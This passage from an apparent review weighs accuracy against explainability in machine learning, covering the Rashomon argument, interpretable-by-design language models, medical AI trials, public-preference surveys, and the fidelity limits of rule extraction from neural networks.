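Dziugaite and colleagues treat the Rashomon argument as the case in which restricting the models adds little approximation error compared with what it saves in estimation error. Other cases are equally possible. If the full set contains a model with almost no errors, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m, where C measures the capacity of the set and m is the number of training cases. If the readable set contains no such model, its estimation error may shrink only in proportion to √(C/m). Suppose C is 100 for the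 full set and 10 for the readable set, and m is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the limit is 0.01 for the full set and about 0.03 for the readable set, so the readable set no longer has the advantage. This is most likely to matter for tasks with little noise, where Rudin also expects the Rashomon effect to be weaker.

Requiring a readable model may also make the right answer very hard to find, even when a readable version exists. Dziugaite and colleagues return to rules made of three lists of conditions. No efficient algorithm can always learn such a rule in its short form unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the algorithm may give its answer in the long form, it can learn efficiently whenever some three-list rule fits the data perfectly. However, the long form takes more data to learn, and with 30 yes-or-no inputs it has 60³ = 216,000 possible requirements.

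Rudin agrees that finding readable models is often computationally hard, but argues that the effort is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. The search can also be fast. The CORELS algorithm found the best possible list of if-then rules for one set of criminal records in under a minute. Rudin responds to the argument that opaque networks find hidden patterns by saying that a readable model might also be able to use any pattern important enough to improve a network's predictions. Researchers would have to give the model a form that can express the pattern, which may be difficult if they do not know what the pattern is.

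### Training a network to have an explanation

Two papers from 2026 extend the case for explainable design to large language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that post-hoc methods look for a correspondence between activations and human concepts that training never created. Standard training rewards a network only for its predictions, so nothing ensures this correspondence.

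Madsen and colleagues, of the company Guide Labs, give several examples. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Other methods delete a word and see how the output changes. If the network has never been trained on text with missing words, its response may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the word's importance.

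Their alternative is to build the explanation into training. The network regularly sees text with words masked out, so it learns how to respond when a word is missing. Its score for each possible output word is a sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + residual

The residual is the part of the score that no concept accounts for. Because the score is the sum of its parts, removing one concept's contribution at this stage changes the score by exactly that amount. Guide Labs used this approach to train Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues claim only that the model can provide reliable answers to certain questions about its outputs, not that people can understand the whole model.

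Madsen and colleagues show that ordinary training does not guarantee a valid explanation, but a network might still develop readable structure without being trained to. They accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, and researchers can test a proposed explanation by changing the network's activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Their argument is therefore a reason to demand such tests, but it does not prove that post-hoc explanation must fail.

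They also object that two equally accurate networks can have contradictory explanations. This objection is less persuasive, because if the networks work differently, faithful explanations of them should differ. The contradiction is a problem mainly for people who want to learn about the world from the explanation, and they would face the same problem when choosing one readable model from a large Rashomon set.

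Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make a stronger claim, that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They set three requirements for a model that a person with limited time can understand:

- The model and the person mean the same thing by each concept.
- The concepts fully determine the output, so changing anything else leaves it the same.
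- The model combines the concepts in ways that are simple enough for the person to follow.

Developers can encourage these properties by penalising violations during training, or guarantee them through the architecture. Barbiero and colleagues argue that a model can have these properties and still compute anything an unrestricted model can, and they report that language models built this way match opaque equivalents.

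On their own, though, the second and third requirements do restrict what a model can compute. If an image's background helps predict the answer but is not among the concepts, a model that meets the second requirement cannot use it. Barbiero and colleagues get around the tradeoff with a residual channel, a path for information that the named concepts do not cover. This can remove the limit on accuracy, but the concepts then explain only the part of the prediction that does not pass through the residual. Madsen and colleagues therefore require developers to report how much of each prediction the residual accounts for.

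## The case for letting the task decide

A third view is that neither side is right in general, because the value of an explanation depends on who receives the output and what they have to do with it. Townsend and colleagues put explainability first for a doctor who has to justify decisions to others, and accuracy first for a fully automated task with less at stake. They still see some use for an explanation in the automated case, because people may learn something from what the system has learned.

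In the first case, a person answers for the decision and a patient's health is at stake, while neither is true in the second. Many systems fall between the two. For example, a wrong decision by a car's automatic emergency brake can kill someone, but nobody justifies each decision it makes.

Knowing a system's field is also not enough to decide whether explainability should come first. Townsend and colleagues use medicine as their example of explainability coming first, while Crook and colleagues suggest that performance might come first in medicine and explainability in the courts. Both could be right, because medicine includes many tasks. Choosing which scans a radiologist reads first is a different task from recommending an operation the patient must agree to.

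### Putting weights on accuracy and explainability

Crook and colleagues formulate this view as an optimisation problem. The higher the weighted sum of a system's performance and explainability, the lower its running cost. Developers choose what to build, refine, explain and deploy to minimise the total cost over time. The moral, financial and reputational risks of the task determine the weights.

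Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an opaque model scores 95 out of 100 for performance and 20 for explainability, and a readable one scores 90 and 80. If explainability has weight *w* and performance has weight 1 − *w*, the readable model has the higher total when:

90(1 − *w*) + 80*w* > 95(1 − *w*) + 20*w*

This holds for any *w* above 1/13, or about 0.08. But if the readable model deserves only 30 for explainability, *w* has to be above 1/3. So the result depends heavily on the explainability score, which has no agreed scale. The formula makes developers state their priorities, but they have to choose those priorities some other way.

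One option is to ask the people who will read the explanations. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) had volunteers rate how well they understood each input in two data sets, one about customers changing service provider and one about physical signs of smoking. They then kept the five inputs that people understood best out of the ten most useful for prediction, and they report that accuracy stayed high. However, the volunteers were not the intended users, and the team had not yet tested whether the resulting explanations were easier to use.

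Crook and colleagues also include time in the tradeoff. They agree with Rudin that building an accurate, readable model is worth a lot of expert work when the stakes are high, but point out that the same effort could go into explaining an opaque network. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same amount of time and effort.

### Reliability without a known mechanism

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not require its AI systems to be explainable. He wrote that people who demand explanations are applying a standard from fields such as structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to say why a bridge will stand. Medicine often does not meet that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works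 is still uncertain.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than a good explanation, and that this applies to a neural network as much as to a drug. Choosing a less accurate model means more missed diagnoses and more needless tests. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for these harms.

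London's argument supports only opaque systems that have proved accurate at a specific task, on data from varied settings and preferably in a trial comparing them with existing care. London would discourage using them for anything beyond that task.

London gives an example of why this limit matters. A neural network predicted deaths among pneumonia patients more accurately than the alternatives did, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. London argues that such a network can be valid for predicting deaths under standard care but not for deciding who needs intensive care.

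That seems right, but the example also supports the other side. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients there had also received the extra care. Someone had to notice the pattern before anyone could ask which uses the network was fit for.

### The reply from defenders of readable systems

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with aspirin is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, but deny that it shows accuracy should always come first. They mainly object that London assumes a more accurate system will make patients healthier. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician interprets it properly and acts on it.

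Research on algorithm aversion describes people who keep rejecting a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is more common when the person is an expert, has seen the program make a mistake, or thinks the program seems opaque. A very accurate system that doctors ignore could do less good than a slightly less accurate one that they use well.

Accuracy may also matter less for some uses. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some pathologists (doctors who examine tissue samples) wanted a system only to point out suspicious regions. One said it "doesn't have to be very accurate", since the pathologist would look at the region anyway. Knowing why the system picked out a region may be more useful for this purpose.

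Their argument about adoption is weaker. They say that if enough clinicians prefer readable systems, developers have a reason to build them, even if the preference is a prejudice, because an unused system helps nobody. But good trial results or better training might change clinicians' minds, and then patients could have the more accurate system.

Hatherley and colleagues do not think post-hoc explanations solve the problem. They distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached an output, from a justification, which gives a reason to think the output is right. Highlighting part of a breast scan may show what the network responded to, but it gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change their mind. The distinction matters for Townsend and colleagues' doctor, who has to justify decisions to others. Readable models have the same problem, because a doctor can follow every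 step of a decision tree and still have no reason to believe its rules are medically sound.

Both sides judge a system by its effect on patients, so much of their disagreement is about what effect to expect before anyone has measured it. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems benefited patients. There is now better evidence from breast cancer screening.

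### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the procedure. In the AI-supported group, a neural network rated each woman's risk from her mammogram. One radiologist read the images rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

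The researchers planned three analyses, the first of which covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. That difference was just short of statistical significance, and false positives were 1.5 per cent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists.

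Gommers and colleagues published the full results, for about 106,000 women, in January 2026. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women who did not have cancer. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test only whether AI support was no worse on this measure.

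This is the kind of validation London asks for, and it also meets much of Hatherley and colleagues' objection, because the researchers tested the network and the radiologists together. They did not need to explain how the network rates an image to show that the combination found more cancers. However, radiologists still read every mammogram, so the results do not show how the network would perform alone. The researchers also did not include a group whose radiologists used a readable model, which might have done as well. The evidence is strongest for detection, which matters less to patients than avoiding advanced disease or death.

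### How many errors reviewers have to catch

When no trial has compared an opaque system with a readable one, a simple calculation shows what a less accurate readable system would have to achieve. Suppose the opaque system is wrong on 5 of 100 cases and the readable one on 10, and a human reviewer checks every output. Let *d* be the share of the opaque system's errors that reviewers catch, and *c* the share of the readable system's errors. The readable system leaves fewer errors if:

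10(1 − *c*) < 5(1 − *d*), or equivalently *c* > (1 + *d*)/2

If reviewers catch none of the opaque system's errors, they must catch more than half of the readable system's errors for it to end up with fewer uncaught errors. The required share falls as the gap in accuracy narrows. If the readable system were wrong on 6 cases instead of 10, reviewers would need to catch only more than a sixth of its errors, or at least two.

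The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and never overturn a right answer. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that both systems are as accurate in use as they were in testing. The second column below shows how many errors remain with the opaque system if reviewers behave differently, and the third shows how well reviewers must then do with the readable system.

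| What reviewers do | Errors left with the opaque system | Share of the readable system's errors they must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Catch none of the opaque system's errors | 5 | More than 50% |
| Catch one of the opaque system's errors | 4 | More than 60% |
| Catch none of them, and overturn 4 of the opaque system's right answers | 9 | More than 10% |
| Catch none of them, and overturn 2 of the readable system's right answers | 5 | More than 70% |

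The third row represents algorithm aversion. If doctors distrust the opaque system enough to overrule it when it is right, it loses most of its advantage. The fourth row shows the opposite risk, that reviewers will second-guess good outputs because they can read the model.

This helps explain Townsend and colleagues' two cases. In a fully automated task nobody reviews the outputs, so the readable system leaves 10 errors and the opaque one 5. A doctor may do much better with the readable system, especially if the doctor has information that the system lacks. For example, a doctor who sees that a decision tree did not use a patient's medication has a specific reason to overrule it. But readability does not guarantee that people will catch many of the errors, and they can accept a wrong output because its explanation is clear.

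Counting errors also leaves out other reasons for wanting an explanation. Someone refused a loan may want to know why, and may have a legal right to know, even if the refusal was correct.

### What people say they prefer

Surveys and experiments can show how much accuracy people say they would give up for an explanation. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, selected to resemble the population of England. They questioned expert witnesses and debated for five days, then voted on which of three systems should make decisions in four situations. The first system was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions. The second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors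 mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Situation | Less accurate, full explanation | As accurate, partial explanation | More accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit the view that the task should decide. In the medical cases, they thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting donor kidneys. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where people need to know that they have won but not the order the balls came out in. In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they thought there might be no single best candidate and an explanation could help applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could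 help offenders change, and many worried about biased data.

The contrast between medical and other uses is probably real, but the study may exaggerate it. The witnesses in the medical cases included people close to those affected, such as a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses in the other cases were people who would use the system. The recruitment result also came mostly from one jury. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three.

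*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with a total of 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 uses, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings differed little between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 across the uses, and again rated explainability as more important when the stakes were higher.

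The results changed when people had to give up accuracy to get explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans used a slider to choose between the two for five uses, including allocating vaccines and hiring staff. On average they preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, which was also when they cared most about explanations. Similarly, 13 of the 36 jurors said an explanation was at least fairly important for kidney matching, but only 3 voted for a system that provided one.

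The average preference in the slider study was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. The design may also have favoured accuracy, because one end of the slider was a "not at all accurate" system, which would be useless however well people understood it. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

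They also find the preference worrying, because people accept opacity most readily where unexpected consequences would do the most damage. They point out that a drug with an unknown mechanism can be dangerous when a patient takes it with another drug. The medical practice that London defends carries this risk, and hospitals that combine several opaque systems could face it too.

### Where the preferences conflict

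Other groups have given nearly opposite answers. In *The Need for Knowledge Extraction*, Percy, Garcez and colleagues (2016) polled 40 people at a conference on responsible gambling whose audience included gambling companies, regulators, academics and treatment providers. Respondents were asked whether they would prefer a system that detected problem gambling with 90 per cent accuracy but that they could not explain, or one with 75 per cent accuracy that they fully understood. Seventy per cent chose the less accurate system and 20 per cent the more accurate one. The sample was small and far from random, but it consisted of people who might have to use such a system and defend its results.

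Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, although the survey did not mention any loss of accuracy. They suggest that patients are used to relying on other people's decisions, whereas physicians have to answer for their own. If so, people's preferences depend on their role as well as the task.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because members of the public also disagree with one another. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,027 Danish adults, who each made 12 choices between imaginary medical AI systems that differed in six features. Whether a physician had final responsibility accounted for 46.8 per cent of the features' total influence on the choices, explanation for 27.3 per cent and performance for only 6.6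 per cent.

The Danish result does not necessarily contradict the British juries, because the survey included no system that performed worse than a physician. Nobody had to accept substandard care in return for an explanation. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including such systems would probably have given performance more weight. Their method also gives each feature a score, and adding the scores shows how attractive a combination was. Three combinations are especially relevant to the juries' choices.

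| System | Performance score | Explanation score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better than a physician, no explanation | 0.27 | −0.84 | −0.57 |
| As good as a physician, less explainable | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.59 |
| As good as a physician, equally explainable | −0.32 | 1.11 | 0.79 |

The first two rows roughly match the jurors' third and second systems, and the Danish respondents found them about equally attractive. The respondents strongly preferred the combination in the last row, which the jurors could not choose because their only fully explained system was less accurate than an expert. The conflict is therefore partly due to the two groups having different options. The rest is harder to explain, since the jurors cast 64 of their 72 medical votes for the unexplained system and only 7 for the partly explained one. Five days of evidence and debate may have changed the jurors'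 views, or the two populations may differ.

All these researchers collected their answers before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few people had knowingly relied on an AI system for anything important. The choices were also hypothetical. People's preferences are relevant to what a public service should offer, but they cannot show which system would leave fewer errors.

Some of the treatment providers that Percy and colleagues interviewed suggested using both kinds of system. The more accurate one would identify gamblers who might need help, and the readable one would help staff decide what to say to them. This assumes that both systems respond to the same behaviour. But if one is right in 90 per cent of cases and the other in 75 per cent, they must disagree on at least 15 cases in 100. Staff could then approach a gambler whom the readable system classifies as safe and have no explanation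 to offer.

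## Why making continuous values discrete loses fidelity

The case for explaining a network after training depends on how much the explanation has to leave out. Quantisation loses some information before any rules are written, because it divides each activation's range into bins. The rules then depend only on which bin each activation falls in.

### The ceiling on fidelity

Call each combination of bins, one per activation, a cell. Any set of rules over the bins gives the same answer to every input in a cell. If the network answers yes to some of those inputs and no to others, the rules must get some of them wrong. The best they can do is to give the network's most common answer in each cell, so the highest possible fidelity is:

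ceiling = sum over all cells of (share of inputs in the cell) × (share of those inputs that get the network's most common answer)

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) proves a version of this for accuracy. If several cases have identical features but different labels, any rule list gives them all the same label, so the number it misclassifies is at least the number with the less common label. The same proof works for fidelity if the network's answers replace the true labels.

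For example, suppose a network has two activations that vary independently, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The network outputs yes when their sum exceeds 1. Labelling each activation low or high, with the cut at 0.5, gives four equally likely combinations. If both activations are low, the network always outputs no, and if both are high, it always outputs yes. If one is low and the other high, it outputs yes half the time, so any fixed answer is wrong for half of those inputs. An explanation that uses only these labels can therefore match the network on at most (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4, or 75 per cent, of inputs.

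Dividing each activation into *n* equal bins gives *n*² cells. The line where the sum equals 1 runs diagonally through *n* of them and splits each in half. These *n* cells contain 1/*n* of all inputs, and the rules get half of those inputs wrong, so fidelity can be at most 1 − 1/(2*n*).

### More bins and longer explanations

Adding bins raises the ceiling, but the rules that reach it get longer.

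| Bins per activation | Ceiling | Cells | Rules that reach the ceiling | Cells with ten activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 4 | 1 rule, 1 condition | 1,024 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 16 | 2 rules, 3 conditions | About 1 million |
| 10 | 95% | 100 | 5 rules, 9 conditions | 10 billion |
| 50 | 99% | 2,500 | 25 rules, 49 conditions | About 10¹⁷ |

With four bins, the two rules are "yes if the second activation is above 0.75" and "yes if the first is above 0.5 and the second above 0.25". Each further rule adds a step to a staircase that approximates the diagonal line. The network's calculation, which adds the two activations and compares the total with 1, is shorter than most of these rule sets. The rule sets are long because the network's answer depends on the sum of the two activations, and each bin describes only one of them.

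Richer conditions can avoid some of this loss. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rules to match a network's outputs, and let a condition compare one input with another. A single condition can then express "the first is larger than the second", which no finite number of bins could reproduce exactly. Their algorithm can also treat the number of conditions as a second objective, looking for rule sets that cannot become shorter without losing fidelity, or more faithful without becoming longer.

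Adding bins increases the number of cells much faster when there are more activations, because *k* activations with *n* bins each give *n* to the power *k* cells. If the boundary between yes and no is reasonably smooth, doubling the number of bins per activation roughly halves the loss. But it multiplies the number of cells by 4 for two activations and by 1,024 for ten. Townsend and colleagues extracted rules from layers with 512 filters each, so even on-or-off coding allows about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations per layer.

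No rule set has to list every cell, because one rule can cover many of them. Some forms of rule are also much more compact than others. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, use rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". They pick the rule R with the lowest value of:

L(R) = E(R) + βC(R)

E is how often the rule disagrees with the network about whether a unit is on, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity is penalized, like the penalty in LIME. C depends on the logarithm of the rule's length when written out in full. "At least 5 of these 13" therefore counts as 1,287 combinations of five conditions each, or 6,435 conditions, even though a reader can understand the short form immediately.

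The effect of the added length on readers is less certain. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states that people's ability to understand a model falls dramatically as the number of predicates (the separate conditions its rules can test) increases. Lage and colleagues found a milder effect in their experiments, mainly on speed.

### When quantisation loses nothing

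The ceiling is 100 per cent when the network's verdict never varies within a cell. This is true of the toy loan network if both activations are cut at 0.5. Unit A's activation is 0.12 for a jobless applicant with a clean record and almost 0 for a jobless applicant with a missed payment. The rules treat both values as "off", but they lose no fidelity because the network gives both applicants the same verdict. They would lose fidelity only if they also had to reproduce the network's scores.

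Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) give a larger example in *NeuroRule*, an earlier and unrelated method of the same name. They trained a network to sort imaginary people into two groups using a known rule about age and salary. They then removed all but 17 of its 386 connections, which left three hidden units with activations between −1 and 1. Their algorithm clusters each unit's activations as follows.

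1. An activation joins the nearest cluster if it is within a set tolerance, and otherwise starts a new one.
2. The average of each cluster replaces the activations in it.
3. If the network's accuracy falls below the required level, the algorithm reduces the tolerance and starts again.

A tolerance of 0.6 was small enough to preserve the accuracy. The three units had 3, 2 and 3 clusters, which gave 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 cells. Lu and colleagues listed the network's output for each cell, traced the clusters back to the inputs, and recovered the original rule exactly.

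Before training, salaries were divided into bands of 25,000 and ages into bands of 10 years. The choice of data helped preserve fidelity because every boundary in the original rule fell on the edge of a band. If the rule had changed at age 45, which is inside a band, no rules over those bands could have reproduced it.

### Errors through a chain of layers

An explanation of several layers has to chain rules together, using the on-or-off values from one layer's rules as inputs to the next layer's rules. If two inputs produce the same values at the first quantised layer, all later rules must treat them alike, even if the network gives them different outputs. The chain's fidelity therefore cannot exceed the best fidelity achievable from that first layer's discrete values.

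The rules for each layer also make errors. If five layers of rules are each right 95 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and every error changes the final answer, the whole chain is right only 77 per cent of the time. Real errors may do less damage, because they can cancel out or affect a unit that later rules ignore. For example, if rules predict each of a layer's 512 filters correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they get all 512 right for only 0.6 per cent of inputs, but the chain can still work if later rules use only a few of those filters.

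Townsend and colleagues found that as they added layers to the chain, accuracy fell and the rule set grew exponentially. They attribute the fall in accuracy to information loss. Odense and d'Avila Garcez argue that a hierarchy of rules for a deep network soon becomes too complex to understand unless each rule is extremely simple, so they explain layers separately.

Errors can also build up with other kinds of approximation. *Threshold-Based Early Stopping of Accumulations in Neural Networks with Binary Activation* (2026) describes a way to save computing power by stopping the sums inside some units early. In one version, approximating only the fully connected layers reduced accuracy by 0.41 percentage points from 88.45 per cent. At the same setting, approximating all eight eligible blocks of layers reduced it by 6 to 15 points. The two cases differ in the kind of blocks approximated as well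 as the number, so compounding errors may not explain the whole difference.

### Recurrent networks and Kolen's objection

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds its activations back into itself at each step, so they can carry information about earlier symbols. Researchers often explain such a network with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table of which state follows each combination of state and symbol. To extract one, they record the network's activations on test sequences, divide the activations into cells and treat each cell as a state. They then record which cell follows which and merge equivalent states.

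Running a recurrent network for a hundred steps is like chaining a hundred layers, so small differences in activation can grow over time. Kolen (1994) argued in *Fool's Gold* that this can make the extracted automaton an illusion. The automaton treats all activation patterns in a cell as one state, but two patterns are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Being close together does not guarantee this, because in some networks nearby patterns move apart exponentially.

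One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at each step and drops the whole-number part. The output is A, B or C, depending on which third of the range from 0 to 1 the number is in. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the outputs agree for seven steps. At the eighth step the numbers are 0.800 and 0.056, and the outputs are C and A. Dividing the range into small enough bins would put these two starting points in different bins, but other pairs would still share one, and doubling the number of bins delays their separation by only one step. The next state of an automaton extracted from such a system appears random, although the system is deterministic.

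Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three state units. A thousand starting points, all within 0.01 of a central point, produced different outputs by the seventh step. By the fiftieth, they had spread across the whole region the network visits. Kolen accepted that clustering works for feed-forward networks, which have no feedback loop, because their layers keep nearby points close together.

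Kolen also argued that the choice of cuts can change what kind of machine the network appears to be. Suppose an observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. Each run of "right" is followed by a run of "left" of almost the same length. The pooled records of wheels spinning at many different speeds form a language that no finite automaton can describe, because the runs it would have to match can be arbitrarily long. Dividing the same wheels into three regions instead of two gives a language that needs an even more powerful kind of machine.

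How far Kolen's objection applies depends on whether nearby patterns spread apart or come together. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that with enough training a recurrent network can become a true finite automaton. They attribute this to attractors, patterns that draw nearby patterns towards them. Small differences then shrink at each step, and an automaton can describe the network exactly.

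Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to answer Kolen by experiment. They trained networks to recognise seven simple languages made of 0s and 1s, such as strings that never contain three 0s in a row. For each language they trained ten networks with random starting activations, and extracted an automaton from each using 3 to 15 clusters. On average, 75 per cent of these attempts gave a correct automaton, with rates from 50 to 100 per cent depending on the language. Many attempts failed because they used too few clusters, which merged separate states and made the transitions between them look random.

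Wang and colleagues conclude that extraction is very insensitive to initial conditions. But they varied the starting activations from one network to another, whereas Kolen's point was about nearby patterns within a single network. They also chose only languages that a finite automaton can describe. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives the theorem that separates these languages from others. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if, whatever continuation is added to both, the resulting strings are either both in the language or both outside it. A finite automaton can describe a language only if there are finitely many groups of equivalent beginnings. A language in which some 0s must be followed by the same number of 1s has infinitely many groups, because each number of 0s needs a different ending.

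One of Wang and colleagues' own results also supports Kolen's caution. After 40 rounds of training to recognise strings without three 0s in a row, a network classified every short test string correctly, and so did the automaton extracted from it. On strings of 200 symbols, the automaton was always right, but the network was right only about 1 per cent of the time. The automaton would work far better than the network if it replaced it, but its fidelity as an explanation of how the network handles long strings is only about 1 per cent.

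### Where to place the cuts

A filter in an image network produces a grid of activations. Townsend and colleagues add up the sizes of these activations and count the filter as on if the total is above its average over the training images. Equal partition is just as simple, and divides each activation's range into bins of the same width.

Cutting an activation's range at the mean or the halfway point ignores the network's output. Suppose a single activation is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the network outputs yes only when it is above 0.9. The mean and the halfway point are both 0.5. An explanation that uses only whether the activation is above 0.5 can match the network on at most 90 per cent of inputs, no better than always answering no. With a cut at 0.9, it can match the network on 100 per cent.

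Clustering places the cuts in the gaps between groups of similar activations. It can also group whole patterns across many units, so that the researcher chooses the number of cells. With equal partition, that number grows exponentially with the number of units. Clustering works well if training has already separated the activations into distinct groups, but evenly spread activations have no such gaps. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) also lists methods that treat every recorded pattern as a separate state. This loses nothing on the recorded sequences, but the starting automaton has as many states as there are recorded patterns.

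Methods based on decision trees do use the output. They try many cuts and keep the one that makes the outputs on each side as similar as possible. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes two versions for data with known labels. One chooses each feature's cut separately, and the other considers the cuts already made. The difference matters in this section's first example, where the network outputs yes if two activations add up to more than 1, because the best cut for one activation depends on the value of the other.

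| How the cuts are chosen | Cuts | Cells | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, two equal bins, or each cut separately by uniformity | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 75% |
| First cut at 0.5, then the best second cut | 0.5 and 0.25 | 4 | 81.25% |
| Both cuts together, for the highest fidelity | 1/3 and 1/3 | 4 | 83.3% |
| Three equal bins per activation | 1/3 and 2/3 on each | 9 | 83.3% |

Choosing both cuts together gives as high a ceiling as three equal bins, with fewer than half as many cells. Townsend and Kasioumis, who helped develop the mean-threshold method, later described a more elaborate procedure in a patent, *A Quantization Method to Improve the Fidelity of Rule Extraction Algorithms*. It trains decision trees to imitate the network and takes candidate cuts from them. It then extracts rules using various combinations of these cuts and keeps the combination that gives the highest fidelity. Fidelity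 is the right quantity to maximize, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of units.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose a new set of input thresholds for each unit they explain. This fits each rule to its unit but makes the rules harder to read together. The same unit may count as on at 0.2 in one rule and only at 0.6 in another, so readers cannot simply substitute one layer's rules into the next.

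Research on decision trees suggests that a few well-placed cuts can be enough. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) takes cuts from a large, accurate collection of trees and discards the least important cuts. It proves a limit on the resulting loss, but notes that discarding too many cuts makes it impossible to match the original model. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) compares 40 to 60 cuts chosen this way with all 3,000 to 5,000 possible cuts, and finds almost no difference in training loss. These results are about trees fitted to data, and a network's internal activations may need more cuts.

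A more drastic option is to make the activations discrete during training. Das and Mozer built a recurrent network called DOLCE that clusters its activations as it learns. They assumed that the task needs only a finite set of states, which inaccurate weights have blurred.

Other networks use a step function, which jumps from off to on at a threshold. These networks are hard to train because the step is flat everywhere except at the jump, and training relies on a slope to adjust the weights. The straight-through gradient avoids this problem by using the discrete value to compute the output and the slope of a simple continuous function to adjust the weights. Kolen describes a forerunner from 1993, in which Zeng, Goodman and Smyth gave a recurrent network discrete states but kept the continuous function for training.

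If a layer's activations are discrete from the start, the network's output cannot vary within a cell of that layer, so rules over the cells can reproduce that output exactly. The rules may still be too long to read, and requiring discrete activations may make the network less accurate.

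## How much fidelity rule extraction loses in practice

In published experiments, the fidelity lost in rule extraction has ranged from none to more than 20 percentage points. ERIC, the method of Townsend and colleagues, is a useful starting point because it does not alter the network, so any difference between the rules and the network comes from the extraction.

### ERIC's results on road scenes

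Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on VGG16, a standard image network with 13 convolutional layers followed by a few ordinary layers. A convolutional layer applies many small pattern detectors (filters) across the whole image, and each of the last six convolutional layers has 512 filters. The team trained each network to tell apart three kinds of road scene. They trained ten networks, one for each possible set of three from desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets.

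1. It ran the training photographs through the network and recorded each filter in a chosen layer as on or off, depending on whether its total activation was above its average.
2. It grew decision trees up to five levels deep that predicted the network's output from these on-or-off values. A branch stopped growing if the next split would leave it with less than 1 per cent of the photographs.
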